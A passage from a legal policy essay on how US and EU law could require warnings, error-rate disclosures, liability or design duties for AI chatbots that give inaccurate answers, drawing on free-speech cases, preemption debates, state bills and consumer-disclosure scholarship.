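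In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed clinics, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court also objected to a second notice, which required unlicensed centres to state only that they had no medical licence. That was a fact about the centres themselves, but California had not shown that the harm it wanted to prevent was more than hypothetical, and the law could require the notice in as many as 13 languages. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or required disclosures of uncontroversial facts about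 commercial products.

Lower courts have since disagreed about what makes a fact controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a Berkeley notice telling phone buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Later panels of the same court rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried and baked food, and for the weedkiller glyphosate. California called glyphosate "known" to cause cancer. State law allowed that word on the basis of one recognised body's finding, but ordinary readers would take it to mean that scientists agreed, when in fact they disagreed.

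A court can also block a required notice because it is too large. The Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's health warning on advertisements for sugary drinks because it took up a fifth of the advertisement, when the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would be effective.

A federal trial court in New York has been friendlier to disclosure. The state's pricing law requires some sellers to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Retailers sued, and Judge Jed Rakoff upheld the law in October 2025. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025), he found the sentence factual because sellers have to display it only when it is true. The retailers feared that customers would read it as an accusation, but he considered this speculation. He also thought that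 public debate about algorithms did not make it controversial that a particular shop used one, and he rejected the view that *Zauderer* covers only notices that correct a misleading advertisement. The retailers have appealed, and National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) argues that he should not have used the lenient test.

The appeal is before the Second Circuit, whose rulings would have governed a challenge to the AI bill. That court upheld calorie counts on restaurant menus under *Zauderer*. But in August 2026 it struck down a New York City law that made delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the court did so because the law compelled the apps to disclose information about their customers, "not simply information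 about services they provide".

### Three notices under the same test

Suppose first that New York requires a general chatbot to display the words "Answers may be inaccurate". The notice describes the company's own service, so it avoids the fault in the delivery law. It is also true of every chatbot, as developers admit. CCIA argues that courts have accepted compulsory warnings only where the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes, and that this is not such a case. The Berkeley ruling suggests a lower standard, but the notice should meet even CCIA's, since scientists don't dispute that chatbots make mistakes.

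The state would next have to show that the notice is justified. Testers have found enough errors in AI answers about voting, money and medicine to show a real harm, and one line on a screen is a small burden. But experiments on general warnings found weak and mixed effects, which hurts the state's case. Under *Zauderer*, a reasonable connection between the notice and informing consumers would probably be enough. Under the *Central Hudson* test, the state would have to show that the notice directly advances its aim, and a company could cite those experiments to argue that it does not.

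A company's best argument against a required warning, made by ICLE, is that a chatbot's answers are themselves protected speech. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law requiring every newspaper to print "Articles may be inaccurate" on its front page, although the sentence is true of every newspaper. CDT (2025), a digital rights organisation, distinguishes compelled "speech about speech" from factual commercial disclosures, and courts tend to review the former more strictly. New York's legislature nevertheless passed a bill in June 2026 that would require labels on news substantially composed with AI. Calvert (2026) questions that bill in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*.

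The newspaper comparison is a serious problem for the state, but it is imperfect. Editors choose each article and stand behind it, while a developer sees almost none of its chatbot's answers before users do. A company that relied on the comparison would also be claiming the answers as its own expression, and Google argued the opposite when the Munich publishers sued it over an AI Overview. A court in New York would probably uphold the notice on a general chatbot, though the Second Circuit's decision in the retailers' appeal could change that.

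Requiring the same notice on a tool that only writes fiction would probably fail First Amendment review. Fiction is neither accurate nor inaccurate, so the notice gives readers no relevant fact. Readers also don't rely on stories as fact, so the state has no deception to prevent. The burden is slight, but *NIFLA* requires a harm that is more than hypothetical, even for a true and simple notice. A state could reply that a novelist might ask the tool what a loaf of bread cost in 1580 and believe the answer, but that would justify a notice on the research feature, not on the stories.

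Hochul's concern was therefore sound for some of the systems the bill covered, but a court would not necessarily have struck down the whole bill. A challenger who wants a law struck down entirely on free-speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. ChatGPT writes stories, but people also ask it about tax and medicine, and those questions justify a notice below its message box. Still, the legislature could easily have limited the definition to systems offered to consumers that answer factual questions, leaving out fiction tools and staff chatbots.

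A required error rate is the hardest of the three to judge. At first sight it looks like a calorie count, a number about the company's own product that helps people compare products. California requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block that law. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they helped the public compare AI models. An error rate would help the public do that even more than a summary of training data does.

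But Bernal then applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, because the law was not aimed at misleading advertising, and he warned that xAI might still win later. On that approach a state would have to defend the scope of the figure as well as its truth. Requiring error rates in forty subjects, including ones in which mistakes do little harm, might go further than necessary. (The case is on appeal. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a brief in support of California, so the free-speech organisations are not all on the companies' side.)

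Unlike the calorie, the hallucination is also not a settled unit of measurement. *Comments* (2026), submitted to the FTC by the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports more transparency and accepts that companies might one day have to publish benchmark results. But the groups think today's benchmarks are too flawed for this. Scores often depend on things other than the ability a test is supposed to measure, and a law requiring companies to publish them now would probably raise First Amendment concerns. For now, the groups would use benchmarks to check claims that companies choose to make.

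Their doubt is reasonable for a score covering "accuracy" in general, but less so for a narrow test with agreed answers. The share of income tax questions that a chatbot got wrong is a fact about a particular test. Requiring a similar figure for foreign policy would make a company publish the examiners' opinions as a measure of its own errors. Naming the examiners wouldn't necessarily make the figure uncontroversial. California offered a version of the glyphosate warning that attributed the finding to one agency and reported that another disagreed, and the Ninth Circuit still found it controversial.

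A state can avoid most of the compelled-speech problem by publishing the reliability figures itself. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court suggested that California run its own information campaign instead of requiring clinics to post notices. If a regulator tested AI systems and put the results on its own website, no company would have to say anything, though fewer people would see the figures there than beside the message box.

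### Can federal law override a state's warning?

A state law that respects free speech can still fail if federal law overrides it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also find preemption implied when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 aimed to replace differing state AI laws with a single, light national policy. Section 7 required the FTC's chairman to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". This led to the FTC's 2026 proposal. As Arnold & Porter explain, the FTC concedes that its statute does not expressly override state law, but argues that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers conflicts with the federal ban on deception.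 Its main example is a Colorado law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. That law takes effect in January 2027 and might lead companies to alter outputs to avoid liability for discrimination.

Like ICLE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signers reply that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. They say the Colorado law requires documentation and consumer notices, and divides responsibility for discrimination already illegal under state law. They also deny that the FTC can settle the question by announcing a policy. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission issued an order against the cable company Comcast to enforce its own policy statement on open internet access, and an appeals court overturned the order because a policy statement gives an agency no new power. The only preemption case the FTC cites concerned natural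 gas, an industry over which Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control, and Congress has given the FTC no similar control over AI.

The order's structure supports the objectors. Section 8 calls separately for draft legislation to override state laws, which would be unnecessary if a policy statement could do it. The objectors seem right about the policy statement, but the FTC could still sue a company for deception and argue in court that a particular state law was no defence. A judge would then have to decide whether the two laws conflicted.

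Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to argue that some state laws are obstacles to federal law because they push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose. Even if that argument is correct, it does not cover a bare warning such as "Answers may be inaccurate", which deceives nobody and puts no pressure on developers to change answers. A company can display the warning and still obey Section 5 of the FTC Act. Requiring a company to disclose its error rate should be safe too, unless the state's answer key counted a true answer as false and so rewarded developers for changing it.

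Other parts of the order bear more directly on warnings. Section 4 told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, so that a Justice Department task force could consider challenging them. Section 6 told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards. A First Amendment challenge would again involve *Zauderer* and *NIFLA*, and the national standard would depend on whether the commission has any authority over AI models. An act of Congress is the greater threat to warnings required by states, because Congress could forbid them in a sentence, as the federal cigarette law did with some claims about warnings.

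### The limits on a national warning in Europe

In the European Union, a company challenging a national warning requirement would rely less on free speech than on single-market law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fully harmonises its field, so a member state may not protect consumers' economic interests more strictly than the directive does. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a Belgian ban on selling products in bundles. Belgium could stop bundles that misled customers but could not ban bundles in general. Similarly, Italy can act against DeepSeek for a misleading omission under the directive's rules, but a new Italian statute requiring the same warning on every chatbot would be much harder to defend.

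Under the EU's e-commerce directive, an online company is regulated mainly by the member state where it is established, and other member states can restrict it only under narrow conditions. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Austria could not use this exception to impose general duties on platforms established in other member states, because the exception covers only measures aimed at a given service. OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company, so the directive would be an obstacle to an Italian law covering all chatbots, though it would not protect a company based in China.

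The AI Act, too, aims to stop member states from restricting AI systems except where the Act authorises it. Its transparency article leaves room for other national disclosure duties on deployers, but that clause does not mention providers. A national law might therefore have a better chance of applying to an airline that uses a chatbot on its help desk than to OpenAI as the provider of ChatGPT.

A state might get around the directive on unfair practices by presenting a notice about medicine doses as a health measure, because the directive leaves national rules on the health and safety of products in place. The state would then have to show that the notice is proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for its purpose, no more restrictive than necessary, and not excessively burdensome. The Court of Justice expects a member state that restricts trade to support its case with evidence or analysis.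 A one-line notice is hardly a burden, but the state would have to explain why it expects parents to act on it.

The EU's own legislature has more freedom. It could require a warning in all 27 countries, for example by adding one to the proposed Digital Fairness Act, and harmonisation would be an argument for it. The duty would still have to be proportionate and respect the freedoms of expression and business in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But on complex policy questions the Court of Justice normally intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. In 2016 it upheld health warnings covering 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs, more than three times the share ruled too large for San Francisco's soft drink advertisements.

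## Duties that do not depend on the user reading anything

Even a lawful, well-worded warning leaves the user to find the errors. Legislators could instead require the company to find them. Whether they should depends partly on who can do it with less time and money.

### Five hours for each error

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose an airline's chatbot handles 100,000 chats a month and gives a wrong answer in 1% of them. Customers can't tell which 1,000 answers are wrong, so they would have to check all 100,000 to catch every error. At three minutes each, the checks would take 5,000 hours, or five hours per error. If customers' time is worth $20 an hour, each error costs $100 to find.

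Checking pays off less as the chatbot improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, customers would spend fifty hours on each error they caught.

Sensible customers would check an answer only when a lot of money was at stake. If 1% of answers are wrong, a three-minute check is worth the time when a wrong answer would cost more than about $100. On this reasoning, Moffatt should have checked, but it isn't worth the time for someone asking about the size of a cabin bag.

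The airline has options that would take less time, such as passing the 5% of chats in which the chatbot is least certain to its staff. Suppose those 5,000 chats include 600 of the errors, and an employee who knows the rules spends six minutes on each chat. That would take 500 hours of staff time. Customers would also have to wait, most of them needlessly, because the chatbot would have answered correctly in 4,400 of the chats. If each customer waits ten minutes, the total rises to about 1,330 hours, or 2.2 hours per error. That is still less than half the time customers would spend checking.

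The company can prevent repeated errors even more easily. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how companies respond to AI incidents, reports that Air Canada noted the mistake about bereavement fares so that it could update the chatbot. A single correction protects everyone who asks later, which Moffatt could not have done by checking the answer.

The comparison is less favourable to users of general chatbots when the question is about one shop's refund period, because the developer cannot keep track of every shop's rules and a customer can find the right page in a minute. But thousands of people ask for the capital gains tax rate, so the developer can correct that answer with far less effort than it would take all of them to check it.

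### Making the deployer honour the answer

A legislature could require a shop to honour what its chatbot tells customers about refunds. If the chatbot says the refund period is 60 days, the shop would have to accept a coat returned on day 45, even if its actual refund period is shorter. The shop would then pay for its chatbot's errors and would have a reason to prevent any that cost less to prevent than to honour, without a regulator telling it how. Moffatt obtained roughly this result, but only by going to a tribunal and proving carelessness.

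Companies would pass some of the cost on to customers. If the airline's 1,000 monthly errors cost customers an average of $100 each, honouring them all would cost the airline $100,000, or $1 per chat. Customers already bear that $100,000, but it falls only on those who get wrong answers. The rule would spread the cost through slightly higher prices for everyone, as insurance does. If the extra dollar makes the chatbot more expensive than human staff, the airline may withdraw it. Some customers would miss getting answers at midnight, but in that case the chatbot had been saving the airline money only because customers were paying for its mistakes.

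The rule needs an exception for people who trick a chatbot. In 2023 a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet for $1. Contract law generally does not enforce an offer that the other side knows to be a mistake, and a duty to honour answers should not either. A legislature could also avoid the problem by requiring companies to compensate customers for losses instead of honouring the chatbot's answers, since the visitor had not lost anything.

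### Bills in New York and New Jersey

A New York bill takes the compensation approach. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would prevent a business that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative from disclaiming liability for materially incorrect information that causes a customer financial loss. The business would also have to keep the chatbot's answers consistent with its formal policies and terms. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) shows that the original version exempted businesses with 20 or fewer employees and that the amended one does not. Kristen Gonzalez introduced the first version, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9381* (2024), three months after the *Moffatt* decision. Clyde Vanel, who also sponsored the warning bill that the governor vetoed, introduced the current Assembly version.

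A business would escape liability if it corrected the information and substantially cured the harm within 30 days of hearing about it. To qualify, Air Canada would have had to pay Moffatt as well as update its chatbot. This clause gives companies less reason to prevent errors, because many customers never notice them. If only one in ten complains, the airline in the example pays $10,000 a month instead of $100,000. The legislature could fix this by requiring the company to search its chat records and contact everyone who got the same wrong answer.

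The bill would make the company liable and also require an identity notice at least as large as the largest text on the website. Displaying that notice would not excuse the company from liability. A general warning apparently would not either, because the bill forbids disclaiming liability by any means.

It is less clear whether the bill creates liability. Its official summary states that it "imposes liability", but the main clause only stops a company from disclaiming it. A court might still make the customer prove carelessness, as Moffatt had to. It is also uncertain whether the bill covers general chatbots. OpenAI operates ChatGPT, but ChatGPT does not obviously replace a human representative when it answers a question about tax. A separate clause on bodily harm does not require the chatbot to replace a human representative, and it protects third parties, so it would apply to the child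 who was given the wrong dose.

The bill also covers government bodies, so New York City might have had to compensate a café owner who was fined for following its chatbot's advice on tips.

Neither chamber has passed the bill. According to the timeline in PRIA's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*, the Senate version reached third reading, the stage before a floor vote, in March 2025. It returned to committee in January 2026 and will lapse when the legislative session ends this year.

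New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is stricter. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill would classify chatbots as consumer products and could make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. It would apply to customer-service bots as well as ChatGPT and Claude, and to businesses that make chatbots available as well as their developers. Each violation of its specific requirements could cost $5,000. A committee approved it 5–1–1 on 19 October 2026, and in mid-November it was before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

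The bill follows a model written by EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and another advocacy group. The federation's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* responds to fears that companies would withdraw services by saying that the model "does not outlaw chatbots" and encourages safer technology. That response holds for the airline's chatbot but is less reassuring for free general chatbots. A developer earns little or nothing when a free user gets a good answer about a medicine, yet under strict liability it might have to pay for all the harm from a bad one. It could therefore stop giving medical answers that do more good than harm.

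A less drastic option is malpractice liability, which *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) recommends extending to chatbots that offer medical guidance. Doctors are liable for falling below their profession's standard of care, not for every bad outcome. A chatbot would presumably have to meet a clinician's standard instead of the AI industry's own. That would answer Goldman's worry that OpenAI in effect sets the standard by which courts judge it. But a clinician's standard would be demanding for a free service that cannot examine anyone.

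Legislators also have to decide how to divide liability between deployers and developers. New York's proposal exempts developers that only license their technology, so the airline would pay the customer and then try to recover the money under its contract with the developer. That is simple for the customer, but a small shop has little chance of negotiating such a contract. Colorado's new law on automated decisions divides liability in discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes. This is fairer to the shop, but the customer may have to wait while the two companies argue over who was at fault.

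### Prescribing the design

A law could prescribe how companies prevent errors instead of making them pay afterwards. For questions about a company's own terms, the obvious requirement is that the chatbot display the relevant passage of the current policy word for word, with its date. The model can still add a plain summary. Displaying the passage prevents the model from inventing a rule, but it fails if the software retrieves the wrong clause.

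A chatbot that finds no relevant passage should decline to answer or pass the question to an employee. It could also explain why, for example by saying, "I can't find a rule on refunds after travel, so I'm connecting you to an agent." This disclosure is useful because it appears only when there is a problem. The developer of a general chatbot has no airline staff to take questions, but it can refer people to the tax authority or a pharmacist.

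A company that must pay for wrong answers but loses little by withholding right ones will withhold too many. Some proposals would make this worse. New York's Senate Bill 7263 would bar chatbots from giving substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give (Yolin, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). A parent who has lost the leaflet and asks for a dose at two in the morning might then get no figure, even if the chatbot could have quoted the official one. LegiScan's *NY S07263* records that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026. A related bill from August, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10675* (2026), is before the same committee. Its list of professions includes medicine, pharmacy and law but not accountancy, so it would not address wrong tax rates.

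A regulator can discourage needless refusals by measuring them alongside errors. Keeping a prescribed design up to date is harder. Retrieval is a sensible requirement for today's chatbots, but developers may find something better, and a company could comply by installing a poor retrieval system. A duty to reduce errors by any method avoids both problems if it sets a target. DeepSeek promised Italy that it would reduce its errors but set no target.

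### A duty to tell the truth

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) proposes a duty on developers to reduce "careless speech", which means answers that sound plausible and confident but contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Developers would have to align their models with "ground truth", meaning reliable sources, and draw on a variety of sources instead of repeating whatever appears most often in the training data. They would also have to report publicly on how they do this and involve the public on contentious subjects.

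The proposal addresses a harm that lawsuits mostly fail to address. If a chatbot slightly misinforms ten million people, perhaps none of them loses enough to sue, or even finds out. Wachter and colleagues also argue that developers now have more reason to make answers engaging and limit their liability than to make answers true.

Wachter and colleagues found few existing duties of this kind in EU law. Their best precedent is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete, which had suggested the words "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. Google argued in effect that it was only reflecting what other people had typed. The court held it responsible because users expect the suggestions to have some connection with the name. But Google had to act only after it learned of a violation, and then had to prevent similar ones. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge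 that the ruling does not create a duty to get everything right in advance, and that courts might not extend it to errors that damage nobody's reputation.

Critics will object that the government would end up deciding what is true. Wachter and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that no public or private body should be the "sole arbiter of truth". The duty they propose governs how developers investigate and justify claims, and doesn't prescribe answers. However, someone still has to decide whether a developer has done enough. An official who fines a company because its answers on immigration draw on too few viewpoints is making a political judgement. In the United States, the fine would probably also violate the First Amendment. The argument over the FTC's proposal on accuracy shows how quickly such judgements can become partisan.

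A narrower duty would avoid most of this trouble. The developer would have to correct an error within, say, two weeks of a credible report, but only on questions that already have an official answer, such as tax rates and approved doses. A regulator could test the correction by asking the question a hundred times in different words. It would not have to decide the right answer itself, because an official body has already set it. Using a variety of sources can even make answers to such questions worse. If most of ten web pages are out of date, an answer based on all ten may be less accurate than one based on the tax authority's page.

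Wachter and colleagues would probably find this too narrow, because they want to prevent gradual damage to science, education and public debate. But it would cover many of the errors that cause consumers to lose money or take the wrong medicine.

Their proposal would also include openness about training data and models' limitations, along with fact checking and confidence scores (University of Oxford, 2024). Even if no ordinary user read the public reports, a regulator or an organisation such as Which? could use them to choose what to test.

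### Making companies prove that customers understand

In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the American law professor Lauren Willis would keep the aim of disclosure but replace the prescribed notice with a limit on how many customers may be confused. She compares her approach to pollution control. Requiring a warning is like telling a factory which filter to install, while her approach is like limiting the factory's emissions and letting it decide how to comply.

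*Is time up for mandated disclosure?* (Willis, 2019) proposes that independent experts regularly test a representative sample of a company's actual customers. A good proportion would have to know the main costs, benefits and risks when they could use that knowledge. A company that failed might be fined or lose the right to enforce terms that its customers did not understand. James Grimmelmann, who reviewed the proposal for Jotwell, considers the second penalty the most elegant.

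She opposes prescribed notices because companies control everything around the notice. American officials spent three years refining a mortgage disclosure in the laboratory, but people understood far less of it when researchers added idle chat from a salesperson. A fluent, confident AI answer might similarly distract users from a warning below it. If the law instead limits confusion among users, a company gains nothing by displaying a notice that its own design keeps them from understanding.

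For a chatbot, testers could ask users who had just received a tax answer how often they thought such answers were wrong. Suppose most say about 2% and the true figure is 6%. The developer could pass the next test by telling users the true figure in a way they remember, or by reducing the error rate to 2%. Either would comply with the law, but reducing the error rate is better for users.

British financial firms already work under a somewhat similar rule, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which requires them to support customers' understanding. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) reviews how they do it. One firm tested its communications on vulnerable customers and rewrote them until the customers correctly recalled at least 80% of the key points. But other firms' tests were superficial or poorly documented, and several treated a lack of complaints as evidence that people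 understood. With a chatbot, a lack of complaints would be particularly bad evidence, because users often never discover its errors.

The main objection is that understanding does not necessarily improve decisions. Gillis's *Putting Disclosure to the Test* criticises tests of disclosures for assuming that it does. For example, the explanation that Spearing and colleagues gave their readers lowered trust in AI but did not reduce the article's influence. Willis partly accepts the objection, writing in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (2015) that comprehension may often be "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good transaction, and that teaching customers may cost more than steering them to a suitable product.

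For such cases she proposes testing whether products suit the people who buy them. The equivalent test for a chatbot would be whether its users end up with the right answer. An independent tester could recruit ordinary users, give them tax questions to research with the chatbot, and record the rates they would put on their returns. The developer could improve the results with a better model, a visible source or a well-timed refusal, but a warning would improve them only if it changed what people wrote down. Such trials are expensive, so a regulator would have to limit them to large services and the subjects in which errors do the most damage.

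Willis also suggests starting modestly, by including such tests in settlements with companies that have already deceived their customers. For example, the FTC could have required Workado to show that buyers of its detector no longer believed it was 98.3% accurate on ordinary text.
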